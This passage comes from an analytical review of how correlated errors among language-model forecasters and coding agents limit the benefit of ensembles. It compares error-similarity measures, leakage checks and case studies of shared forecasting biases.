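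The ensemble was useful even though it barely beat the best model, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and a health agency that picked one at random would usually have done much worse. The CDC's influenza ensemble, which also required no such guess, had respectable results, coming second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. But 28 models gave far less protection against error than 28 independent ones would have.

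### Climate models and their relatives

Studies of the ancestry of climate models show that research centres share code and build new models from old ones, yet climate projections often give every model the same weight. Dudley and Eisenberg present climate science more favourably, as a field that already designs its ensembles for diversity.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similarly their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. They used control simulations, which leave out changes such as rising greenhouse gases. Models from the same institution produced similar output, as did successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that used the same atmospheric component. Counting institutions would therefore have overestimated the number of separate models.

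*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that the CMIP5 climate models agreed better with observations than the previous generation, and that the poorest models had gone. However, most of the new models were still strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. A field's models can thus become more accurate without becoming much more independent.

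In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared how 24 climate models simulated the twentieth century and estimated that they were equivalent to roughly eight independent models. Only part of the overlap came from models built at the same centre, as there were similarities across the whole ensemble.

One response is to give less weight to models with close relatives. In a scheme that Knutti and several colleagues published in 2017, the weight of model i is proportional to

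exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Here Dᵢ is model i's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The two σ values set how quickly the weights respond to these distances. Suppose an ensemble contains three equally accurate models, two of them identical and the third very different. The identical models each have a denominator of 2, so together they receive half of the total weight, rather than the two thirds they would receive in a simple average.

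Such schemes penalise models for being similar, but models can be similar because they share a mistake or because they are both right. If every centre improved its model until it matched the real climate, the models would be nearly identical and the penalty would be pointless. Choosing σ_S, which determines how alike two models must be before they count as relatives, also requires judgement. Scientists can check the models against past climate, but the projections that matter most are for decades that have not happened yet. Anyone trying to determine whether three forecasting agents are independent on a question about 2040 has the same problem.

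### What carries over to language models

Eckhardt and Lee's argument requires only that some inputs are harder than others for the population that writes the programs, so it applies to language models as well as to students. Two recent studies tested this on programs written by language models. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the programs produced, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429.

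Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but these agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from several companies' models and were written in three programming languages.

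Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and the other programs easily outvoted it because they did not share its faults. Voting gave much less protection against mistakes that programs had in common. On the 419 common inputs, a randomly chosen program failed about 38% of the time and a team of three about 31%.

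In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model, and changing the prompt made little difference. No combination of models beat the best single model, which suggests that people should check whether they need an ensemble before building one.

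Those percentages partly reflect uneven difficulty, because the calculation of how many shared failures to expect from independent models treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this and analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Most of the twelve models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest models avoided one mistake that many of the others made, and their failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models might do better.

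The most worrying result for forecasting is that programs can fail in different ways yet share an underlying mistake. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but reading them showed that most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Forecasting agents could likewise give 60%, 75% and 90% for an interest rate cut while all assuming that inflation will keep falling. A reader could not detect this shared assumption from the spread of their forecasts.

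The software results may not fully apply to forecasts. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are independent draws from a population, so they tend to fail together only because some inputs are harder than others. Language models may have learned from the same documents or from one another's output, which could make them fail together more often than difficulty alone would predict. To detect this, researchers must first adjust for difficulty.

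A program's answer is also either right or wrong, whereas a good forecast can end up far from the outcome by chance. If ten perfect forecasters each say 80% and the event does not happen, they all have an error of 80 percentage points. Across many questions, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, although none of them made a mistake. Knight and Leveson could treat every joint failure as evidence of a fault in at least two programs, but a joint error by forecasters does not necessarily mean that any of them was at fault.

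## Measuring what forecasters share

Language models' forecast errors include both surprises nobody could have foreseen and any mistakes the models share. Researchers who want to know whether models share assumptions have to separate the two, which a simple error correlation cannot do.

### Three models and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw a question's title and background and had to reply with a single probability, without explaining its reasoning. Spiro then calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

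| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Average error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not reported |

The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and puts their effective number at about 1.3. But that is the limit the formula approaches as more such models are added, and for three models it gives 1.18.

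The three models don't amount to a single oracle, though. Subtracting one model's error from another's on the same question removes the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts. Spiro's figures imply that this gap had a root mean square of about 28 percentage points, and that the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the 0.161 of the best single model. Three runs of one model at the low-randomness setting Spiro used would have differed much less, and averaging them would have improved the score much less.

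The study also differs from current practice. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the paper does not specify the version of Claude Sonnet. Forecasting agents search for news and reason before they answer. The models in the study could do neither, so the correlations describe their first guesses from memory.

### How chance raises the correlation

Let q be the best probability that the forecasters' information supports, p a forecaster's stated probability and o the outcome. The forecaster's error is then misjudgement plus outcome noise:

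p − o = (p − q) + (q − o)

Two forecasters who answer the same question can have different misjudgements, but q − o is the same for both. If q is 0.7 and the event happens, both forecasters' errors include −0.3.

Write V for the variance of the outcome noise, which is the average of q(1 − q) over the questions. Suppose that each forecaster's misjudgements have variance s² and that the correlation between the two forecasters' misjudgements is r. Misjudgement is uncorrelated with outcome noise, because otherwise someone could use the forecasts to improve on q, and q would not be the best available probability. It follows that:

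- the variance of each forecaster's error is V + s²
- the covariance of the two errors is V + rs²
- the error correlation is (V + rs²)/(V + s²)

If the misjudgements have nothing in common, r is zero and the error correlation is V/(V + s²). With V = 0.12 and s = 0.15, the correlation is 0.12/0.1425, or 0.84. Events with a 14% or 86% chance of happening produce this much outcome noise, so it is not an extreme amount. Two forecasters with entirely separate misjudgements could therefore have a higher error correlation than Spiro's models.

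The error correlation also rises as forecasters improve. If s falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and the misjudgements remain independent, the correlation rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Higher error correlations in newer, more accurate models therefore do not necessarily mean that the models' assumptions are converging.

Outcome noise isn't a problem when the answer is already settled. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), by Begin and colleagues, examines models that decide how a prediction market should pay out after the event is over. The errors of its DeepSeek and Llama agents had a correlation of 0.69. If three agents are each right about 82% of the time and err independently, their majority vote should be right about 91% of the time, but these agents fell short of that. The paper suggests that they often failed on the same questions because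 the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Even without outcome noise, a correlation doesn't show whether the models or their evidence caused the errors.

### What 0.77 implies about misjudgement

The same equations can be turned round to estimate r from Spiro's figures. If W is the variance of the errors and C their covariance,

r = (C − V)/(W − V)

Subtracting each model's squared average error from its Brier score gives an average error variance of about 0.163. Multiplying this by the error correlation, 0.77, gives a covariance of about 0.125. The outcome noise is unknown, but we can use the Metaculus community's Brier score, 0.084, as an estimate. The misjudgement correlation is then (0.125 − 0.084)/(0.163 − 0.084), or a little over 0.5. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number to about 1.9.

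This is illustrative arithmetic, not a result of the study. It assumes that the community made no misjudgements and that the models had the same information as the community. The first assumption makes V too high and therefore r too low. The second could be wrong in either direction. The community could follow the news while a question was open, so part of what looks like the models' shared misjudgement may be ignorance of the same news. But a model trained after the event may have known more than the community did.

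The estimate is sensitive to these assumptions. The misjudgement correlation would be about 0.67 if V were 0.05 and about 0.40 if V were 0.10. So the data are compatible with anything from a moderate to a strong tendency to misjudge the same questions, and don't justify choosing 0.77.

The study contains more direct evidence of a shared mistake, since all three models' probabilities were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Outcome noise tends to cancel over many questions. With V at 0.084 and 568 unrelated questions, chance would typically move the average error by only 1.2 points. Chance matters more when questions concern related events, but it is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. The correlation of 0.77 does not reflect this shared overestimate, because average errors do not affect a correlation.

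### The human benchmark

Spiro argues that 0.77 is high by comparing it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which the paper credits to a 2014 article by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. Correlations that low are hard to reconcile with questions like these. Suppose two people forecast as badly as someone who says 50% every time on evenly balanced questions, which gives an error variance of 0.25. Even if their misjudgements were unrelated, outcome noise of 0.084 would give their errors a correlation of 0.34, and the correlation would be higher for better forecasters. The human range probably comes from a different kind of question or a different calculation.

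Other human groups look less independent. In the survey that Diebold and colleagues analysed, economists' errors about growth were more strongly correlated than the errors of Spiro's models. Surprising outcomes contribute to both correlations.

A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Spiro used only the community's combined forecast. That is enough to show that the crowd was far more accurate than the models, but not that its members were more independent, so the claim that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is unsupported.

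### Answers the models may have known

Retrospective studies like Spiro's ask about events that have already happened, so a model may have learned the outcome in training, a problem known as leakage. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. This rule removed 154 questions, and the average correlation between the models' errors on the remaining 414 was 0.78. Spiro takes this as evidence that leaked questions do not explain the result.

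The check is weaker than it appears. All three models' errors are close to zero on every flagged question, so these questions add almost nothing to the variance or covariance of the errors. Removing them barely changes the ratio between the two, however many had leaked.

The rule is also a poor test for leakage. It misses a question whose outcome only one or two of the models remembered, and it flags questions so easy that any competent forecaster would have said 97%. Since it drops confident correct answers and keeps confident wrong ones, it makes the models look worse, with Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25 on the remaining questions. Removing only questions with errors below 0.05, as the paper describes, should have raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.250 and Claude's to about 0.220, but the paper reports 0.242 and 0.212. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main finding.

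Leakage can hide shared misjudgement as well as distort scores. Suppose two models have correlated errors, and the outcomes of half the questions then leak to each. If the same half leaks to both, their errors remain as correlated as before. If an independently chosen random half leaks to each, each model still errs on half the questions, but both err on only a quarter. The covariance of their errors falls to a quarter of its previous value and the variance to a half, so the correlation halves, even though the models reason about the future no more independently than before.

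Researchers sometimes try to prevent leakage by telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. In one prompt, they give the American interest rate, growth and inflation as of May 2005, tell the model to use no other information from after May 2002, and ask for the interest rate a year later. In another version, they keep the statistics and the 2002 limit but say that the current date is well after the model's release. A model that follows the limit should produce the same range of forecasts for both prompts, since the usable information is the same.

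The models, which included versions of Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, forecast interest rates, inflation and growth, and none of them passed. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that passing would not have proved a model free of bias. They also describe a subtler problem called context bias. A model's training data contains a great deal about the policies, speeches and worries of the period it covers, but much less about the weeks in which someone uses the model to make a real forecast. The model's accuracy on questions from the earlier period may therefore be misleading even if it never learned any of the outcomes. The safest remedy for leakage is to use questions that resolve after the release of every model in the comparison.

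### Agreement on wrong answers

Much of the research on similarity between models uses exam questions, which are plentiful and have known answers. The simplest approach is to ask how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong:

agreement when both err = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both got wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with no common history would agree more often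 than they would by chance.

The measure is good at finding near-duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. But the measure doesn't reflect how often two models are wrong together, and it is useless for yes-or-no questions, where the rate is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

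Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They calculated how far each model's ratings differed from a human's, then correlated these differences between models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. These differences have the same weakness as forecast errors. If the human rated a candidate too harshly, every model's "error" on that candidate would include the human's mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, but they do not separate the human's errors from the models'.

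### Adjusting for chance and accuracy

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to allow for this:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) over all questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give for a question. This is how often they would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its stated probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models gave to the correct answer. With more than two options, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.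 A CAPA value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of exam questions, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found the same with their measure. Part of this trend could come from errors in the answer keys. If the key is wrong for a question, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent mistakes.

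CAPA works less well for forecasts because it mixes similarity with confidence. Two forecasters who always say 70%, about events that do have a 70% chance, are identical and make no misjudgements, but their CAPA is only 0.14 (c_obs is 0.58 and c_exp is 0.51). If they always said 99% about events with a 99% chance, their CAPA would be 0.49. An analyst using CAPA could therefore mistake cautious forecasters for independent ones.

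Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities without using the outcomes:

JSD = H(m) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂)]/2

where m is the mean of the two forecasts and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), a measure of the uncertainty in a forecast. The result is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 for opposite certainties. It treats gaps near certainty as larger: 1% and 10% have a divergence of 0.032, while 50% and 59%, the same distance apart, have one of 0.006. An analyst can calculate it before any question resolves. But it will be low both for models that share a false premise and for models that have correctly understood the evidence, and only outcomes can distinguish the two.

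When two models differ greatly in accuracy, an ordinary correlation between their right and wrong answers cannot get close to 1. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the highest possible correlation is 0.41, which occurs when the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. An analyst who sees this fairly low correlation might add the weaker model for diversity, even though it never corrects the stronger one.

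Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, therefore divides the correlation by its highest possible value. This gives

accuracy-adjusted correlation = (c − pq)/[q(1 − p)]

where p and q are now the shares of questions that the stronger and weaker models get right, and c is the share that both get right. In the example above, the adjusted value is 1. If the models' mistakes are independent, it is 0.

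Ali tested this on ten mid-sized models with freely available weights, combining each of the 45 possible pairs by a weighted vote. On 3,000 graduate-level exam questions, the adjusted correlation accounted for 67% of the variation in how much a pair gained from voting, while the ordinary correlation accounted for none. That advantage did not carry over to the other tests, where the adjusted correlation accounted for 18% of the variation on a second science exam and 8% on a set of digital-forensics tasks. On the forensics tasks, the difference in accuracy between the two models mattered much more. The adjusted correlation also counts each answer only as right or wrong, so it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

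The identical forecasters who always say 70% show how differently these measures can describe one pair:

| Measure | Result | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 1 | same errors |
| Agreement when both err | 100% | same wrong answers |
| CAPA | 0.14 | nearly independent |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | same forecasts |
| Accuracy-adjusted correlation | 1 | same mistakes |

None of these results reveals that the forecasters made no misjudgements.

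### Adjusting for question difficulty

CAPA adjusts for each model's overall accuracy but treats every question as equally hard. In the earlier software example with uneven difficulty, two programs written independently would still have a CAPA of 0.39.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove this effect. The report, published in August on the website Future Shock, uses a model from educational testing:

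probability that model j answers question i correctly = 1/[1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))]

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The residual is the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, minus this probability. If two models' residuals are positively correlated, they fail together more often than expected from the difficulty of the questions.

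Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the models' tendency to fail together was consistent with some questions being hard for all of them. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families. Which models failed together had almost no relation to which companies made them, so counting companies would have been a poor way to count independent models.

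The report has not been peer reviewed and is not about forecasting. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. The published data are also too limited for outsiders to repeat the analysis from the original answers.

Zinner's result and Goel and colleagues' could both be right, although they appear to conflict, because they address different questions. Zinner was explaining why similarity is high in the first place. Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity increases with accuracy, and they wrote that difficulty was not a significant confounder because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions.

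Models can share assumptions even when their residual correlation is near zero. Zinner's method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model believes the same false premise, they will all fail the questions that depend on it, and the method will classify those questions as hard. The jury with traps, described earlier, would have a residual correlation of about zero, because its members vote independently once we know whether a question contains a trap.

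An analyst can use residuals to check whether two models are unusually alike compared with the rest, which helps her avoid near-duplicates. To predict how much averaging the models will improve accuracy, she needs their unadjusted errors, because a shared error makes the average worse even if the question's difficulty explains it.

An independent measure of difficulty would help distinguish the two explanations. If most people answer a question correctly but nearly all models fail, the models are more likely to share a false premise. For forecasts, subtracting the average error on each question would remove the outcome noise, but it would also remove every misjudgement that all the models share.

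### Measurements on newer models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used more recent models than Spiro did. They tested four versions of Claude, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, and two older and smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. They gave each model up to 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without background information or search. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, and 0.62 on questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards. Among the Claude models it rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and between Claude and Qwen from 0.32 to 0.53.

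Li and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar events the models all hedge by forecasting close to the overall frequency of such events. That could raise the correlation even if the models don't misjudge particular questions in the same way. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters give probabilities scattered independently around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both have small squared errors when an event does not happen and large ones when it does, so their squared errors would have a correlation of about 0.80 even though their misjudgements are unrelated. Squared errors also don't show direction, so a forecast 30 points too high counts the same as one 30 points too low.

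Leakage may explain some of the difference between the periods, since different models may have remembered different outcomes from before 2025. The two Qwen models, for which Li and colleagues treat both periods as new, showed a much smaller rise, from 0.51 to 0.56. But the Claude models were not noticeably more accurate on the older questions, which suggests that they remembered few of the answers. The periods are also less cleanly divided than Li and colleagues claim. By their own dates, 480 of the later questions resolved before the training cutoff of Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the models.

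*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also correlates squared errors, using 15 models and 94 questions that it classes as free of leakage. It reports that a statistical procedure for combining the models' forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and that the weights had little relation to individual accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the finding is suggestive at most.

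Aitchison and colleagues report that many of the models they compared made highly correlated predictions, but Grok 4's were less correlated with the others. Outcome noise doesn't affect this measure, because it is calculated without the outcomes. But good forecasters' predictions should be correlated, because they all give likely events high probabilities and unlikely events low ones. Grok 4 could differ from the other models by avoiding their mistakes or by making its own. Its contribution to the best team suggests at least some of the difference was useful.

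Tournaments in which people and bots answer the same live questions can avoid several of these problems. If both groups have the same information, the covariance between two bots' errors is V plus the misjudgement the bots share, and the covariance between two people's errors is V plus the misjudgement the people share. Subtracting the second covariance from the first removes V, so it doesn't need to be estimated, and shows whether the bots share more misjudgement than the people do. Metaculus has forecasts from leading bots and ten professionals on the same 99 questions from spring 2026. The sample is small, but it would give a fairer human benchmark than the range of 0.1 to 0.3.

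## The assumptions language models share and how training produces them

A correlation between two models' errors can show that they misjudge the same questions, but not which assumption caused the errors. To find the assumption, researchers look for errors that run in one direction over many questions, or read the models' reasoning on questions they forecast badly.

### A lean towards Yes

The best-documented shared error is a tendency to overestimate how often events happen. Spiro's three models overestimated by between 7 and 14 percentage points, and events that a model put at about 50% usually happened less than half the time. The silicon crowd of 2023 had overestimated by a similar amount.

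Averaged over the three models, the lean was 25 points for technology, 17 for society, 12 for health, 8 for economics and 7 for geopolitics. Only 24 of the questions were about technology, so chance in the outcomes could easily move the technology figure by 6 points. The lean on technology is probably real, but we can't be confident that it is three times as large as the lean on economics.

It is less clear whether newer agents still lean this way. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch tested agents from four companies on 1,417 questions about the last months of 2025. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages from October, so they could not look up the answers. Liptay and colleagues report that the calibration curves of the three best agents sag, as those of human forecasters do. A sagging curve normally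 means that events happen less often than the forecasts imply.

Their figures also give an upper limit on each agent's overall lean. They calculated the average squared gap between each agent's probabilities and how often the events happened. The square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, so the lean can be no larger than the square root of this figure. That limit is about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Grok 4.20. The actual leans could be much smaller. Some of the improvement since Spiro's models may come from searching for evidence, which those models could not do.

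### Patterns that have stopped

FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three forecasts from the same set of questions. In each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a historical pattern after the conditions behind it had changed.

The Council of the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In each of two runs, the agent gave a 95% chance that the Council would amend them again between 15 October and the end of the year, but it did not. The Council had timed its comprehensive September package to a deadline in mid-October, which left little reason to act again so soon. The agent had found this information and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it concluded that a pause would contradict the established pattern.

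In the second case, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that the official exchange rate would depreciate by at least 8% by the end of the year. The president's party then won a midterm election, the peso rose by about 10% the next day, and the depreciation between 15 October and the end of the year was only about 5%. In the third case, the agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election, because no such election had reached that figure since 2001. The party primary had already drawn about as many voters as recent general elections, and more than two million people voted in the mayoral election.

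The agent's forecasts were too high in the first two cases and too low in the third. An agent that trusts patterns too much can therefore have an average error near zero, because its overestimates and underestimates can cancel. But if several agents trust patterns too much, they will err in the same direction on each question, and averaging their forecasts won't help.

Readers can disagree about which assumption was at fault even when they can see the agent's reasoning. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, gives a different account of the New York forecast. The agent multiplied the primary's 1.1 million ballots by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and forecast 25%. Schwarz thinks the agent worked out the right answer and then became too doubtful of it. That may be too harsh,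 since 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold and an uncertain ratio would justify a forecast not far above 50%. But 25% is still hard to defend given the agent's own numbers.

These cases come from a review of the agent's failures. Expert human forecasters read 130 of its forecasts, including its worst 5% overall and the 5% on which it did worst compared with a more accurate forecaster that FutureSearch had built. They found serious reasoning errors in 24. Liptay and colleagues then ran the agent again and kept only the cases in which it repeated the error.

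The review also found that the agent sometimes judged a question by the most extreme event that would count as Yes. In FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, it gave a 15% chance of at least one American drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela, citing the country's Russian-supplied air defences. Those defences would matter far more to a long air campaign than to a single drone strike. The agent also took public threats too literally. When the president of a Nigerian university union said the next stage of its strike would be total, the agent gave a 72% chance of a new national strike, although he had said the union would meet before deciding. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement with the government.

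At other times the agent's forecasts did not account for what a government wanted. It gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill that had stalled repeatedly. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. None of the agent's 17 searches had mentioned the summit. FutureSearch's more accurate forecaster had given 70%, citing the summit as a reason, so it was possible to see the summit's relevance before the vote.

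A review of bad forecasts can't measure how harmful these habits are overall. Trusting historical patterns usually improves forecasts, and the questions where it worked were unlikely to be among the 130. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in twenty of its 95% forecasts. The comparison with the better forecaster helps separate poor reasoning from bad luck, but Liptay and colleagues note that they may have overfitted that forecaster to these questions.

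The reviewers read only Claude Opus 4.6's work, which is the more serious limitation for the question of shared assumptions. Schwarz writes that FutureSearch could not be sure whether agents running GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also retreated from their own conclusions. The cases show assumptions that Claude Opus 4.6 makes repeatedly, which matters to anyone who averages several of its runs, but they do not establish that other models make the same ones.

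### The same mistakes across companies

Some evidence compares models from different companies. Liptay and colleagues selected 200 questions on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made forecasts that scored badly or varied between runs, then ran the Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions and on the right side for 36. So Claude struggled with many of the same questions as Gemini, but some of those questions must have had surprising outcomes. The researchers could not tell these apart from questions that were too hard or for which evidence was missing.

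They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten elements of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each agent's written explanation. Considering how the forecast might be wrong was among the top three in 10% of explanations by Claude Opus 4.6, 7% by GPT-5.4 and 4% by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 38% by FutureSearch's forecaster. An agent that rarely looks for the weak point in its argument is unlikely to notice a false premise, and agents from three companies shared this habit. The comparison favors FutureSearch's forecaster, though, because its explanations followed a set structure, while the other agents received a simple prompt with no forecasting advice.

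The most recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), which tested eight models from six companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on 287 questions. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026. One question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% that month. Without search, the models gave probabilities between 60% and 83% because the bank had left the rate unchanged for a long time, but the bank raised it. With search, the models found a split vote, guidance from the governor and rising inflation, and none gave more than a 30% chance of a hold.

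In that example, the models without search had no articles in common to mislead them. They shared the expectation that a pattern would continue, and recent evidence corrected it. Their first forecasts weren't necessarily unreasonable, since most central banks that have held rates for a long time hold them again at the next meeting. But all eight models drew the same conclusion from the same kind of precedent, so their agreement added little to the ensemble.

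Search did not always correct the models. With or without it, they gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Wang and colleagues also counted 76 questions on which the models' average Brier score, both with and without search, was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. On 28 of them, none of the eight models beat that score. Each model made only one forecast per question in each setting, and the count includes events nobody could have expected, so 28 is an upper limit on shared misjudgement in this group of questions.

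### What models may have learned from human writing

Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from overlapping text, because their makers tune them towards similar ideas of a helpful answer, and because they all use the transformer, the standard design for language models. Researchers have run controlled experiments on only one possible cause, preference optimisation, and those experiments did not involve forecasting. For the other possible causes, we have correlations and plausible explanations.

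People write down their misconceptions, and models learn to repeat them, which suggests that training text may be a source of the models' shared assumptions. Spiro looked for evidence of this in forecasts by comparing the models' average error on each topic with that of the Metaculus community, separating questions that resolved before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. If models learned their assumptions from human writing, they should overestimate the same kinds of event that people overestimated before ChatGPT, when forecasters could not yet have taken their views from it.

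| Topic | Models | Community before ChatGPT | Community after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16 questions) | −8.1 (8 questions) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. Across the five topics, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with the community's earlier errors. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases instead of introducing new ones, and therefore risk reinforcing mistakes people already make.

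A correlation calculated from only five topics is weak evidence. If the two patterns were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.053). The correlation also depends heavily on technology. Without that topic, it falls to 0.55, and with four topics, unrelated patterns would produce a correlation at least that strong 45% of the time.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the models and the community forecast many of the same events. If unusually few of the 16 early technology events happened, both would appear to have overestimated technology, even if their reasoning had nothing in common. With so few questions, this kind of luck would typically move a topic's average by about 7 points. Adding more models would not reduce this error, because they would all be scored on the same outcomes.

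Even a reliable resemblance could have other explanations. People tend to write questions about dramatic possibilities, with background text that explains why the event might happen. This framing could sway a person and a model independently. The models may also have been trained on Metaculus discussions of these questions, in which case they would have learned one group's forecasts rather than biases common in human writing.

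After ChatGPT's release, the correlation fell to −0.28. Spiro suggests that Metaculus users may have noticed the models' overconfidence about technology and corrected for it, but also says the change could be noise. Noise is the better guess, because the later period has only eight technology questions and six health questions, and Spiro's test found that a change this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.92).

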